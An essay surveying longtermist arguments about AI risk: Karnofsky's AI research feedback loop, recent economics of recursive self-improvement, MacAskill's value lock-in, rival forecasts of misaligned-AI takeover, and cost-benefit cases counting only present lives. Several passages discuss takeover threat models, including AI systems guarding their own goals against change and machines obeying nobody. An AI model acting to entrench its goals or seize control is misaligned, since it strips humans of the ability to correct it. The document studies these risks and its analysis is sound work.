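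In the same interview, though, Karnofsky was reluctant to rely on small probabilities. He raised the idea that even a 0.1% chance of living in the most important century might justify much of the same work, but said he wasn't sure it would. Open Philanthropy was basing its decisions on the chance being really good. The case for this work probably needs a vast future to make up for the long odds if the chance is 0.1%, but much less so if it is 15–30%, as Karnofsky himself estimated.

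He was also wary of relying on one moral outlook. In the 2021 New York Times podcast *Ezra Klein Interviews Holden Karnofsky*, Klein described "worldview diversification" as considering several views of the present and future because we aren't sure which is right. A funder who works this way can give longtermism a large share of the money without committing all of it.

By his 2023 interview with Wiblin and Harris, he was arguing against "hardcore utilitarianism", the term used in the interview. He gave reasons for working on AI that were about speed. He said he sympathized with people who would rather deal with problems as they arise, and that if we could do that with AI, he would be tempted to work on something else. But he worried that AI could go from nearly human-level to extremely powerful within months or years, too fast for anyone to learn from mistakes, a worry that someone who cares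 only about those alive today could share.

He added that he would still work on AI full time even if we knew it would do exactly what people told it to. A head of state with terrible values might use it to gain enormous power, and people might mistreat digital minds. People alive today have good reason to fear a tyrant, but the concern about digital minds is mostly for beings who don't exist yet.

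Karnofsky later joined the AI company Anthropic, whose president is his wife, so he has an obvious conflict of interest. According to 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of amazing opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded in July 2025, he gives roughly even odds that things will go well even if humanity remains reckless, which is hardly a flattering estimate for his own industry. The estimate covers many kinds of bad outcome, including some in which people survive. But if everyone died in even a tenth of the bad outcomes, that would be a 5% chance of death, which people could find alarming without considering the distant future.

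### Has the feedback loop started?

When Karnofsky wrote the series, AI that did AI research was mostly hypothetical. By mid-2026, Anthropic was saying that its model Claude wrote 80% of the company's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The Decoder's headline put the figure at over 90%. The 80% figure comes from the company that sells the model, and writing code is only part of research, which also involves deciding what to try and interpreting the results. Anthropic said that human review of the code had become the bottleneck, which it called an example of Amdahl's law. This is what one would expect from Karnofsky's account if AI can do much but not all of the work.

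The Decoder also describes three futures that Anthropic laid out. Progress might stall, which the company thinks unlikely. People might continue to set the direction while a company of 100 does the work of 10,000 or more, and Anthropic believes it is already on this path. Finally, AI might take over its own development completely. Karnofsky's feedback loop needs nearly complete automation, which Anthropic, by its own account, hasn't reached yet.

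In his summary of the series on Cold Takes, Karnofsky wrote that under standard economic models, any technology that fully automated innovation would send productivity to infinity this century. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) show in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* why full automation might not have this effect. They ask when AI progress would become a "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that it would keep speeding up even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stayed the same.

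Better algorithms affect the pace of further improvement in two ways. They can make the next improvement easier or harder to find, and they make AI more capable, so that it can do more of the research. Economists measure such effects with elasticities, which give the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1%. In the simplest version of the model, progress accelerates if

a + (b × c) > 1.

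Here *a* is the direct effect of better algorithms on the pace of improvement, *b* is the effect of more capable AI on that pace, and *c* is the effect of better algorithms on AI's capabilities. If the total is 0.9, making algorithms 10% better speeds up improvement by only about 9%, so the growth rate gradually falls toward zero. If the total is 1.1, the growth rate rises. In industries from farming to computer chips, *a* is well below 1 because new ideas get harder to find. AI's contribution has to make up the difference, and it might not if researchers ran short of data or of computing power for experiments.

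Cunningham and colleagues then roughly estimate how close AI research is to an acceleration that sustains itself. They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests of AI. The acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that each point has added about 9% since the launch of coding agents. Over ten points, gains of 9% would make research 2.4 times as productive, while gains of 15% would make it four times as productive. The feedback loop therefore isn't strong enough yet, but they think it has been getting stronger, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

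The gap between 9% and 15% offers little reassurance. In a note published by METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call their calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They want AI companies to release more data. Outsiders don't know, for example, how much the companies spend on running AI systems to do research.

The calibration also leaves out most of Karnofsky's loop, in which he imagined that AI would raise output, which would pay for more AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues include this in a fuller version of their model, where AI companies use their growing revenue to buy more chips. They say this is already happening at individual companies, but they leave it out of the calibration partly for simplicity and partly because the larger economic loops are slower. Including it would make acceleration easier to reach. But they point out that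 AI might become much better at improving algorithms without improving as much at other economically useful work. This would be acceleration, but it wouldn't be PASTA, which has to advance science in general.

Ord is also skeptical of the most extreme version, in which capabilities go to infinity in a finite time. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), he argues that this is harder than recent economic models suggest, because it depends on how long each trip around the feedback loop takes. Suppose the first trip takes a year, the next six months, the next three, and so on. Infinitely many trips would then fit into two years. But if training and testing a new model always takes at least three months, at most eight trips can fit into two years. Progress could still be faster than exponential. Karnofsky's argument doesn't require infinite growth, since he expected growth to hit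 physical limits, but it does require growth fast enough to compress thousands of years of progress into decades.

If the loop turns out to be weak, people will have more time to adapt, and Karnofsky has said this would make AI less scary and tempt him to work on other problems. His argument about numbers would be less affected, because the 300 million copies come from running a single system that can do a remote worker's job on the computers its developer already used to train it, not from faster research.

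## What We Owe the Future in 2022: AI as a way to fix values permanently

Karnofsky admitted that he could have said more about how AI might keep a society's values fixed for billions of years. MacAskill made that possibility the center of his account of AI. In *Announcing What We Owe the Future* (2022), he called his book "a complement to The Precipice", but the two books differ on the main danger from AI. Ord treats AI as the most likely way for humanity to lose its future. In the description of *What We Owe the Future* on his website, MacAskill warns that AI "could lock us into a perpetual dystopia", while engineered pandemics could "consign us to oblivion". He told 80,000 Hours that he worked on the book from about March 2020 to December 2021, finishing nearly a year before ChatGPT came out.

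### Eighty trillion people

MacAskill's case for longtermism has three premises: future people count, there could be a lot of them, and we can make their lives go better. He doesn't think any of these is particularly controversial. He supports the first with an example from Parfit, which the philosopher Michael Plant recounts in a scholarly review, *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future* (2023). A hiker drops broken glass on a trail, and if a child is going to cut herself on it, it doesn't matter whether she does so next week or in a hundred years.

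The second premise concerns how many people are still to come. Like Ord, MacAskill starts from the million years that a typical mammal species lasts. He told NPR (2022) that humans have existed for 300,000 years, which leaves 700,000. If the population stays at its present size for that long, eighty trillion people are still to come, or ten thousand for each person now alive. The critical review *What We Owe the Past* also quotes the eighty trillion estimate. The arithmetic works if eight billion people are alive at any time and each lives for 70 years. The estimate doesn't include digital people or anyone living in space.

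The total depends directly on both assumptions. Our World in Data assumed 11 billion people and 800,000 years, and got 100 trillion births. With one billion people, the same calculation gives 9.1 trillion. Scott Alexander, in *Book Review*, supposed that humanity lasts 500 million years and got 50 quadrillion people, more than 600 times MacAskill's figure. MacAskill also gives a more cautious estimate in an endnote to *What We Owe the Future*. Over a million years, a population one-tenth the size of today's would live a total of 775 trillion years, about 200 times the 3.7 trillion years that people have lived so far.

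So a smaller population weakens the argument only slightly, but an early end to humanity would weaken it much more. If the risk of catastrophe stayed at Ord's one in six per century, humanity could expect to last about six more centuries. Only about 70 billion people would live in that time, less than a thousandth of MacAskill's figure. The lifespans of other mammal species are a poor guide to ours, because no other mammal has built nuclear weapons or learned to track asteroids.

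MacAskill opens the book by asking readers to imagine living every human life in order. Almost all of that combined life is still ahead of them, so they would be foolish to ruin it now. Peter Wolfendale, who reviewed the book for The Philosopher, objects that this presents what we owe to the future as something we owe to ourselves. Self-interest alone would then be reason enough to be careful. Wolfendale grants that this is an allegory, not an argument, but he thinks it blends into one of MacAskill's main metaphors, that of humanity as an imprudent teenager.

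His objection matters because the allegory assumes that person-affecting views are wrong. A reader who imagines living all eighty trillion lives will think of extinction as her own early death, but on a person-affecting view, nobody dies early when a possible person never comes to exist. A defender could reply that the allegory is only meant to make readers impartial, and that MacAskill argues for the value of new lives in a later chapter. There he ends up close to the total view, except that, as Plant explains, he thinks a new life makes the world better only if its well-being is above a low threshold.

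Plant has two complaints about the premises. The first is that the conclusion doesn't follow from them. Philosophers matter, there could be many of them, and we can make their lives go better, but nobody thinks that helping philosophers is a key moral priority. Replying that there will never be eighty trillion philosophers doesn't solve the problem, because a group can be enormous and still be nearly impossible to help. So MacAskill can't get from the claim that something is bad to the claim that it is a priority by counting people. He also has to show that we can help them more than we could help somebody else.

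Plant also objects that people in the far future are hypothetical. People on the other side of the world exist whatever we do, while almost everyone in the far future will exist only if we act in certain ways. Alexander quotes a joke about such views by Levin, an EA Forum user. Ten years after you leave the broken glass, you see a child cut herself on it. You feel terrible until you remember the theory that hypothetical future people don't matter, and you shout to ask how old she is. The joke is a good answer to anyone who ignores all future people, but Plant accepts that a particular person who is going to exist counts just like a present one, so he can say you should have picked up the glass. He has more trouble with a policy that affects which children are born, where the Non-Identity Problem leads him to think the third premise is false.

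### Significance, persistence and contingency

MacAskill judges the long-term value of a change by multiplying three factors, which the EA Forum's entry *What We Owe the Future* defines in his words. Significance is the average value a state of affairs adds while it lasts, persistence is how long it lasts, and contingency is how much it depends on what someone did.

long-term value = significance × persistence × contingency

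MacAskill's longest example is the abolition of slavery. He argues that slavery ended largely because a small group of moral radicals began a political campaign that got the British Navy to enforce a ban on the slave trade. Many people assume that economic change would have ended slavery anyway, but he thinks that without these radicals it might still exist everywhere today.

Suppose that a world without slavery is better by some amount S every year, and that abolition lasts for the 700,000 years our species may have left. If slavery would otherwise have continued for that whole time, contingency is 1, and the abolitionists' achievement is worth 700,000 × S. But if somebody else would have ended slavery 300 years later, the abolitionists made a difference for only 300 of those years. Contingency then falls to about 0.04%, and their achievement is worth 300 × S, which is smaller by a factor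 of more than 2,000 even though abolition is just as good and lasts just as long.

Plant considers 300 years generous. Campaigners for the rights of women, gay people and animals often had the same ideas at around the same time, so he suspects that any one group brings change forward by decades. In *What We Owe The Future*, her review for the magazine Asterisk, Kelsey Piper calls abolition an astonishing triumph but says it was mostly justified by its benefits to people who were already enslaved, and to their children and grandchildren. She also wants to know how many people have tried to shape the distant future and failed. MacAskill shows that it is possible to change the values of later centuries, but someone deciding where to give money needs to know how often such attempts succeed.

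### A dictator who doesn't age

MacAskill compares a society's moral views to molten glass, which people can still blow into many shapes but which is cooling and might soon set. He calls this setting value lock-in, which he defines as an event that causes one value system, or one set of them, "to persist for an extremely long time". Rulers have long wanted this. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted only twelve years, but the Han dynasty in China entrenched Confucianism for more than a thousand.

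AI could make lock-in last much longer. MacAskill means artificial general intelligence, which could learn as many kinds of task as people can and do them at least as well. The economist Robin Hanson quotes the steps of his argument in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*. People can copy software exactly, so an AI system can back itself up and outlive any computer it runs on. A ruler could give such a system his own goals and have it act for him, or specify in detail the future he wants and build a machine to bring it about. He might even upload his own mind. Most tyrannies have ended because the tyrant died and his successors wanted something else, and each of these methods would prevent that.

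Even an immortal ruler could lose a war, so MacAskill adds that values would last longer if a single system became dominant everywhere and had no rivals to force a change. He thinks conquest may be the most likely way to reach that point. A company might also become dominant, and he compares the power AI could give a private group to that of the East India Company, which in effect ruled large parts of India.

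Lock-in also makes the timing of abolition matter more. Britain passed its act to abolish slavery in 1833. If abolition had been due 300 years later, in 2133, but somebody had used AI to fix the world's values in 2100, those values would have included slavery, and it would have become permanent. Piper sees this as the main reason to think that changing people's values today could affect the distant future. She says a longtermist who doesn't believe in lock-in has little reason to try.

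MacAskill discusses AI takeover in the same chapter because he thinks it is a mistake to group it with extinction risks. Like Ord, he thinks some takeovers would leave people alive. Even if a takeover killed everyone, the machines, unlike a pandemic, would carry on a civilization of their own, and he considers it an open question how good that civilization would be. He concludes that the transition to advanced AI will decide "which civilisation continues", not whether one does. So he asks what values a dictator with obedient machines would hold on to, and asks the same about machines that obey nobody.

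MacAskill groups AI takeover with value lock-in, which makes sense to someone looking back from a million years in the future. But the grouping plays down the deaths of the people the machines kill. Their deaths would matter most to them, and it would make no difference to them whether the machines went on to build something worthwhile.

MacAskill's remedy is to keep values from becoming fixed too soon. He favors free speech, political experiments, and as much cultural variety as possible. He also wants a long reflection like Ord's before anyone locks in values or settles other star systems. He suggests that international norms might stop any single country from becoming too populous, much as antitrust law stops a company from taking over a market. He admits this is paradoxical, because people would have to lock in some institutions first to prevent a thorough lock-in of values.

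### Would the values really last?

Hanson agrees with most of the book but not with this part. He thinks MacAskill has mixed up two processes. In one, an immortal power takes over the world and forbids change. In the other, many groups compete until the fittest values win, and nobody has to be in charge.

Hanson's main argument against the first process is that immortality produces neither conquest nor stable values. A world of many competing immortals is easy to imagine. Firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely, but their values often change a great deal. Software doesn't age either, but people keep changing it, and it stops working properly as the systems around it change. Some people expect AI to keep its values in a separate part that nothing else can alter, but Hanson doubts it. He thinks the only scenario in the book that could produce a permanent takeover is Bostrom's, in which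 one AI system quickly becomes more capable than all of humanity combined. He has long been skeptical of that scenario too.

MacAskill's partial answer is that a firm's values change because its founders leave and new people arrive with their own ideas, whereas copies of a single program need not be replaced by newcomers. A system with a goal also has a reason to protect that goal, as Ord's Lego robot did. But having a reason to protect a goal doesn't guarantee that the system can. Over a million years it would have to repair itself, redesign itself and deal with situations that nobody foresaw, all without a single lasting mistake about its goal. Nobody has seen a machine do this for even a century.

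Hanson adds that even a power that ruled the Earth couldn't rule forever, because it would meet competition from expanding aliens in roughly a billion years. This is little comfort, since a billion years is more than a thousand times longer than the period MacAskill used to estimate eighty trillion future people.

Hanson's most practical objection is that a central authority strong enough to limit competition between countries and protect a long reflection would also be strong enough to lock in its own values. He says that MacAskill doesn't consider this risk. MacAskill did notice a similar problem, the lock-in paradox, but he doesn't solve it, because he doesn't explain how the world could give an institution that much power and be sure of getting it back.

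### The odds in an endnote

In an endnote, MacAskill put the chance that misaligned AI takes over this century at about 3%. He gave 30% to economic growth that becomes faster than exponential, perhaps because of AI, and 35% to stagnation, which he considered the most likely of the paths he listed.

Stagnation worried MacAskill for two reasons. A society that stopped inventing things could stay for centuries at a stage where it can make engineered plagues but can't defend against them, and whoever eventually restarted growth might have worse values than ours. He argued that research effort has grown at least 500-fold since 1800 without making productivity grow any faster, so ideas must be getting much harder to find. Populations may also shrink. He pointed out that if stagnation had a 90% chance of lasting a couple of centuries and a 10% chance of lasting ten thousand years, its expected length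 would be more than a thousand years.

This gave MacAskill a reason to want AI as well as fear it, because AI could do the research that a shrinking population couldn't. He wrote that he didn't know whether speeding up AI development would be good or bad.

Eli Lifland, a forecaster who works on AI risk, disputed these numbers in a long review in September 2022. He worked out MacAskill's implied chance of transformative AI by adding the 30% for rapid growth to the 3% for takeover.

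| Forecast for this century | MacAskill | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI | about 33% | 80% |
| Takeover by misaligned AI | 3% | 35% |
| Stagnation | 35% | 5% |
| Average length of a stagnation | over 1,000 years | 600 years |

MacAskill's and Lifland's estimates of takeover differ by a factor of nearly 12, partly because Lifland thought powerful AI was more than twice as likely to arrive. If it does arrive, the chance of takeover is about 9% by MacAskill's numbers and about 44% by Lifland's. Ord estimated a 20% chance of losing our potential if we build a machine more intelligent than humanity.

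Lifland got his 35% by multiplying six probabilities. He put the chance that developers can build power-seeking systems by 2100 at 80%, that they have strong incentives to do so at 85%, and that safe systems are much harder to build than dangerous ones at 75%. He gave a 90% chance that the systems would then do more than a trillion dollars of damage, an 80% chance that they would disempower all of humanity, and a 95% chance that this would be an existential catastrophe. One reader found it suspicious that the answers to six such different questions all fell between 75% and 95%. Another noticed that Lifland had multiplied them wrongly and published 44% instead of 35%. Lifland corrected the mistake and said that after more thought he might end up anywhere from 10% to 90%, so his estimate isn't much firmer than MacAskill's, though he explains it better.

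MacAskill gave some reasons for his optimism when the book came out. He expected AI to help make AI safe. He thought societies were cautious about new technology and governments were happy to slow it down, so people would respond strongly as the danger got closer. He also doubted that AI would improve extremely fast and wasn't convinced that alignment was extremely hard.

In 2025 he put the existential risk from AI at 1–10%, depending on what one counts. The earlier 3% estimate falls within that range, but much of his reasoning had changed. He no longer expected a slow century. His best guess was that once AI fully automates AI research, developers would make three to five years' worth of progress in one year, and he gave a 10–20% chance to a much larger jump. He called this acceleration the key challenge and described the current situation as crazy. He was still unsure whether to speed up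 AI development in the meantime but leaned slightly towards doing so, partly because an earlier start might stretch out the most dangerous period.

### How much space should takeover get?

Piper agrees with MacAskill about how much is at stake but thinks he focuses on the wrong danger. MacAskill thinks people are more likely to learn to set an AI system's goals and then give it the narrow values of the twenty-first century. Piper and most longtermists who work on AI think people are more likely to fail at setting the goals. If developers can't control their systems' goals, better human values won't help, because the systems won't adopt them. In that case, she says, the priority now is to make sure humanity has a future.

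Lifland had a similar complaint about emphasis. MacAskill discusses how people might use AI to entrench their values before he discusses AI takeover, though nobody yet knew how to align such a system. Lifland also worried that readers would feel deceived if they joined the effective altruism movement because of a book about abolitionists and future generations, then learned that most longtermists in the movement consider AI the top priority, many by a wide margin. He preferred to give talented students *The Precipice*, which includes a table of Ord's risk estimates.

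In August, when the book came out, MacAskill had told another reader that he wrote most of it for people who think it is crazy to suppose that anyone can improve the long-term future. He wanted to show them that there are many ways to do it. Ranking those ways would have taken several more books, including one just on the size of the risk from AI, and the rankings would soon have been out of date. This is a fair defense of an introduction. But he had already made a ranking of sorts, and a reader had to find the middle of an endnote to learn that he thought takeover unlikely. (In a reply to Alexander that same year, he agreed that most existential risk comes from AI.)

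The same choice of audience may explain why digital minds hardly appear in the book, except where uploading helps a ruler live forever. MacAskill said he would have written a very different book for effective altruists, with much more about AI and more speculative arguments. Some readers objected that if leading longtermists expect most future minds to be digital, they should tell the public so, however strange it sounds. By 2025 MacAskill was raising the subject himself, telling 80,000 Hours that nobody has a vision of a good society in which humans live alongside trillions of AI beings, and that he, a moral philosopher, had no clue what one would look like.

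### Lock-in on a human scale

The argument about lock-in depends more on counting the distant future than the arguments about extinction do. Even if we ignore later generations, extinction cuts short the life of everyone now alive. Lock-in is bad because of how long it lasts. A regime that makes every year worse by the same amount does 25,000 times as much harm in a million years as in 40, roughly what an average person alive today has left.

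Leaving out space settlement makes much less difference here. MacAskill's eighty trillion people all live on Earth, and a million years under one unchangeable set of values would be a disaster for them even if nobody reached another star. On a strict person-affecting view, though, people born after the lock-in are in the same position as the foragers born after a collapse, and would have grounds for complaint only if their lives were worse than not existing.

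How much value lock-in matters to present people also depends on whose values last. Piper says MacAskill fears a world run forever on parochial present-day values. Many people alive now hold those values and would be comfortable there. The victims would be later generations who might have discovered better values, as the abolitionists did, and animals or other beings whose interests most people still ignore. The case for a reflection that lasts centuries is therefore almost entirely about the future. Plant is right that we already have reasons to prevent wars and pandemics without longtermism, but it is hard to see who would support the long reflection without it.

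MacAskill's claim about likelihood is easier to believe when the values are a tyrant's, because the time scale is shorter. Most of Hanson's doubts are about whether a system could keep its values unchanged for ages, but a dictator who wants to stay in power for 80 years only needs a machine that will guard him, watch everyone else and keep obeying him for that long. The 3% in MacAskill's endnote covers only misaligned AI, so it doesn't include this danger.

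People living under a dictator today can hope that his soldiers will refuse to shoot, or that he will die and someone milder will replace him. If his soldiers were machines and he could live on as software, a woman who was 30 when he seized power might spend the next 50 years without either hope, and her children would grow up under the same ruler.

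## Since 2022: the case made with present lives only

In 2022, a few months before MacAskill's book came out in August, two writers who shared his worry about AI advised the effective altruism movement to stop explaining that worry with trillions of future people. They thought it was enough to make the simpler argument that AI might kill everyone within a few decades, including the person listening. Lewis (2018) had already noted in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* that the usual case for preventing extinction assumes the total view, which many people reject. The two writers proposed leaving that view out altogether.

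### One percent in a lifetime

Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, made the proposal in February. In *Simplify EA Pitches to "Holy Shit, X-Risk"*, Nanda (2022) says that two claims are enough to justify most of what the movement recommends: that AI has at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction in his lifetime, and that biological threats have at least a 0.1% chance. He describes himself as highly skeptical of total utilitarianism and vaguely sympathetic to person-affecting views, and says this makes basically no difference to what he works on.

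He chose 1% as a lower bound that a skeptic might accept, though his own estimate was 10–20%. His reasons for worrying about AI are much like Ord's, but he admits that his claims are strange and that newcomers should be skeptical. He therefore wants to drop the moral philosophy, because each extra premise gives listeners another reason to reject the argument.

A 1% chance of everyone dying is high enough to worry about. Nanda points out that we expect the risk of failure for bridges and planes to be far below 0.1%, and people can agree with this without a theory of future generations. But he also says that a reasonable person could accept his numbers and still think climate change, global poverty or factory farming is a bigger problem. This is a large concession, because his title and summary suggest that the numbers settle the matter. The numbers leave out how much difference another person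 could make.

Suppose there is a 1% risk that AI kills everyone, and 10,000 people who spend their careers on AI safety together remove a tenth of it. With eight billion people alive, that 0.1 percentage point reduction saves eight million lives on average, or 800 per career. Someone who instead gave $10,000 a year for 40 years to a malaria charity that saves a life for every $5,000 would save 80 people. But if the researchers removed only a thousandth of the same 1% risk, each would save eight people on average, a tenth as many as the donor.

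In April, Scott Alexander argued in *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"* that the two outlooks rarely disagree in practice. He cited Cotra's estimate of a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2052, which is soon enough to affect most of his readers. To make the outlooks disagree, he had to invent a choice between certainly rescuing a billion people from poverty and removing a 1% chance of a nuclear war that kills all ten billion people on Earth. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, each option is worth 100 million lives to someone who ignores the future, while a longtermist would much prefer to prevent the war. Alexander then objected to his own example because nobody is ever offered a certain rescue for a billion people.

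### Dying out and no longer existing

Nanda and Alexander describe extinction as an enormous number of deaths. In 2025, Torres took up the separate question of whether extinction is anything more than that, asking why it would be bad if a superintelligence killed everyone.

Torres separates going extinct, which happens to people, from being extinct, which is the state of the world afterwards. The difference is like that between dying and being dead. On what Torres calls an equivalence view, extinction is bad only because going extinct causes suffering or cuts lives short. On a further-loss view, it is also bad that humanity no longer exists, because of the happiness, art or science that will now never come about. Ord and MacAskill hold further-loss views, and so did Parfit. (There are also people who think that the world would be better without us, although most of them oppose killing anyone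 to bring that about.)

If a superintelligence attacked humanity with drones and engineered diseases, people who hold either view would be horrified. Suppose instead that it gave everyone such good arguments against having children that they all freely stopped, and the last person died peacefully 120 years later. An equivalence theorist would have no objection, but a further-loss theorist could think this nearly as bad as the attack. Instant, painless death for everyone is a harder case for the equivalence theorist, who has to decide whether death can harm the person who dies. Epicurus thought death couldn't harm them, but most people disagree.

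Torres accepts an equivalence view, with some qualifications, and still thinks that a violent extinction would be unimaginably terrible. It might be worse than the number of deaths alone would make it, because people couldn't comfort each other, as they do in other disasters, by saying that it isn't the end of the world. Scheffler's doomsday thought experiment gives a similar reason to expect despair.

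Torres, one of longtermism's fiercest critics, agrees with Alexander that extinction caused by AI would be a catastrophe for the people it killed, though Torres is skeptical that it will happen. As long as the AI killed people, extinction would be bad even if future lives counted for nothing. But that doesn't determine how much anyone should spend to prevent those deaths.

### What a small reduction in risk is worth

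In a quick calculation, Alexander estimated that lowering the chance of the apocalypse by one in a million would save about 7,000 lives on average, given a population of roughly seven billion. A charity of the kind GiveWell recommends could save that many for about $30 million, so anyone who counts only present lives should refuse to pay more than that for the reduction. He doubted that this limit would ever matter, because $30 million could probably reduce the risk by much more than one in a million, and nobody can calculate such small changes reliably.

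The same calculation works for a larger project. If a project lowers the chance of everyone dying by 0.01 percentage points (one in 10,000), it saves, on average, 800,000 of the eight billion people alive. At $5,000 a life, the project is worth up to $4 billion.

That reduction depends on two quantities that people often run together, the size of the risk and the share of it that the project removes:

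expected lives saved = people alive × chance that everyone dies × share of that chance removed

Changing either one by a factor of ten changes the answer by a factor of ten. Here is what happens to a project that costs $4 billion:

| Chance that AI kills everyone | Share of the risk removed | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 800,000 | $5,000 |
| 5% | 1 in 1,000 | 400,000 | $10,000 |
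| 1% | 1 in 100 | 800,000 | $5,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 80,000 | $50,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 8,000 | $500,000 |

The top row treats Ord's 1 in 10 as a chance of death, but his figure includes takeovers that people survive. If those made up half of his catastrophes, the second row would apply, and the project would already be less cost-effective than malaria nets. At Nanda's 1%, the project has to remove a hundredth of the risk to match the nets.

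The comparison also depends on how else a donor could spend the money. Every row would fail if the donor knew of a charity that saved a life for $500, while every row but the last would pass if the best alternative cost $60,000 a life.

Counting future people makes most of these differences unimportant. If preventing the catastrophe would allow MacAskill's eighty trillion people to live, the project in the last row saves 80 million lives on average, at $50 each. Even in that row, a longtermist could have overestimated the risk or the project's effect by a factor of 50 and still prefer the project to malaria nets. Someone who counts only present people has to get both numbers roughly right. This is consistent with Karnofsky's position in Cold Takes' *Debating myself on whether extra lives lived are as good as deaths prevented*. He says the danger from AI is so large and so neglected that it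 would be worth working on even with modest estimates of how many people it affects, but he is less sure about working on very small risks.

Even the table is too favorable to the argument from present lives if the catastrophe is far away. A 30-year-old who would otherwise live to 80 loses 50 years if AI kills her now but only ten if it kills her in 40 years. By then many people alive today will have died of other causes, and people born later don't count on this view. Malaria nets mostly save small children, who have most of their lives ahead of them, and do so within a year or two. The argument is therefore much stronger if dangerous AI arrives in the 2030s than if it arrives in the 2080s.

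### Lifland's estimate

A few weeks before reviewing MacAskill's book, Eli Lifland tested the claim that caring about future people makes no practical difference. He thought it would be suspicious if people who cared about future generations and people who ignored them had exactly the same priorities. In *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, Lifland (2022) estimated the cost of several ways of saving a life, counting only current lives.

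| Cause | Dollars per human life, or equivalent |
|---|---|
| AI risk | $375 |
| Farm animal welfare | $450 |
| Biological risk | $1,000 |
| Nuclear war | $1,250 |
| Global health charities | $4,500 |

For AI, he borrowed an old estimate from 80,000 Hours that spending another $100 million a year would reduce the risk by 1%. He assumed the spending would last 30 years, used Ord's 10% figure for the risk, and treated the 1% as a relative reduction. On these assumptions, $3 billion lowers the chance of everyone dying by 0.1 percentage points and saves an expected eight million lives, at $375 each.

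AI comes out cheapest, about 12 times better than global health. But Lifland concluded that giving AI strong priority may require caring about future people, because figures this rough could easily be wrong by a factor of 10 or 100. AI would only match the global health charities if the $3 billion removed about a twelfth of one percent of the risk instead of a whole percent, and nobody could have measured the difference. Lifland was inclined to be more pessimistic than 80,000 Hours. Luke Muehlhauser, who made AI grants at Open Philanthropy, was more pessimistic still, given the projects actually available to fund.

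The table's other estimates are no more reliable. For biological risk, Lifland began with a paper whose figures imply a cost of about $104,000 per life saved. He divided that by about a hundred because its authors had called their estimate conservative. He then said he assumed nuclear war was equally easy to prevent, but he used a cost of $25 billion for a 1% reduction in nuclear risk, while his final figure for biological risk implies $2.4 billion. At the lower cost, preventing nuclear war would cost about $120 per life saved, less than anything else in the table. That would support another of his suspicions, that people who ignore the future should worry more about disasters that kill billions but leave survivors.

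The figure for animals raises a different problem. A farmed chicken lives between 40 days and two years, so most of the hens that benefit from a campaign against cages haven't hatched when the donor gives the money. A commenter on Lifland's post noted that anyone who counts only beings that exist today must exclude most of those hens, as well as people living in the year 3000.

The most damaging objection to the present-lives argument was diminishing returns. A commenter who had written on the subject for 80,000 Hours' newsletter expected the world to spend at least tens of billions of dollars on existential risk over the next few decades. He guessed that a new donor's dollar, added to that spending, would do 10 to 100 times less good than a dollar in the first billion. Applied to Lifland's figure for AI, this gives between $3,750 and $37,500 a life. At that price, someone who counts only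 present lives could easily prefer malaria nets. Lifland thought this plausible but not obvious, since AI safety was such a young field that the first donors might find no easy gains.

Alexander replied in the comments that he couldn't see who the exercise was for. He said ordinary people asked to choose between saving everyone they love and giving chickens bigger cages won't start by comparing costs per life, while a perfect philosopher would first have to answer a dozen other awkward questions, such as whether extinction would be good because it ends factory farming. He said that his own longtermism, such as it was, rested on the thought that extinction would be "extra bad, even compared to many billions of deaths". That is a modest further-loss view, which many people share without knowing any population ethics. But it gives Alexander a reason to prioritize preventing extinction that he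 had told others they didn't need.

### What a government should pay

A charity looks for the cheapest way to save a life anywhere in the world, but a government routinely pays far more than $5,000 to save one of its citizens. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley (2024) use this difference to argue for preventing catastrophes without counting future people. Carl Shulman was an adviser to Open Philanthropy, and Elliott Thornley was a philosopher at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute.

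Their method is ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Economists look at what people pay for smoke alarms, or how much extra they earn for dangerous work, to estimate how much money they would give up for a slightly lower chance of dying. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk, together they would pay $7 million to save one life on average. That total is the value of a statistical life. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

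Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least five billion people. They use Ord's estimates for the next hundred years, which are 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. The chance of avoiding all three is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83%, which leaves a 17% chance of catastrophe. Spread evenly over the century, that is 1.85% per decade. Since a catastrophe would kill at least five of the world's nine billion people, an American alive today has about a 1% chance of dying in one in the next ten years. They say this is about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

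They then propose a package of precautions that they expect to cost less than $400 billion over a decade. It includes vaccines for the most dangerous families of viruses, a system that would search wastewater for new pathogens, arms control, and research on AI safety. They assume it would lower the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points and calculate the benefit to Americans in four steps:

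1. Each American's chance of dying falls by about 0.055 percentage points, five ninths of the reduction.
2. Over 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounted at 7% a year for ten years, because the benefit comes later than the cost, they are worth $646 billion.

The package's benefits therefore exceed its cost, even with the lowest official value of a life and the highest official discount rate. About 80% of the years of life it saves would go to Americans who were already alive in 2025, and their share of the benefits, $517 billion, is enough to exceed the cost. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic. Using that reduction, the main value of a life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

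The case depends on how much the package reduces the risk, which they have judged and not measured. They ask readers to imagine a huge number of worlds that fit our present evidence, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. On their cautious assumptions, the package must remove about a thirtieth of the decade's total risk to break even, which seems a modest requirement for $400 billion. Their preferred figure requires it to remove more than a quarter, a lot for one country to achieve in ten years.

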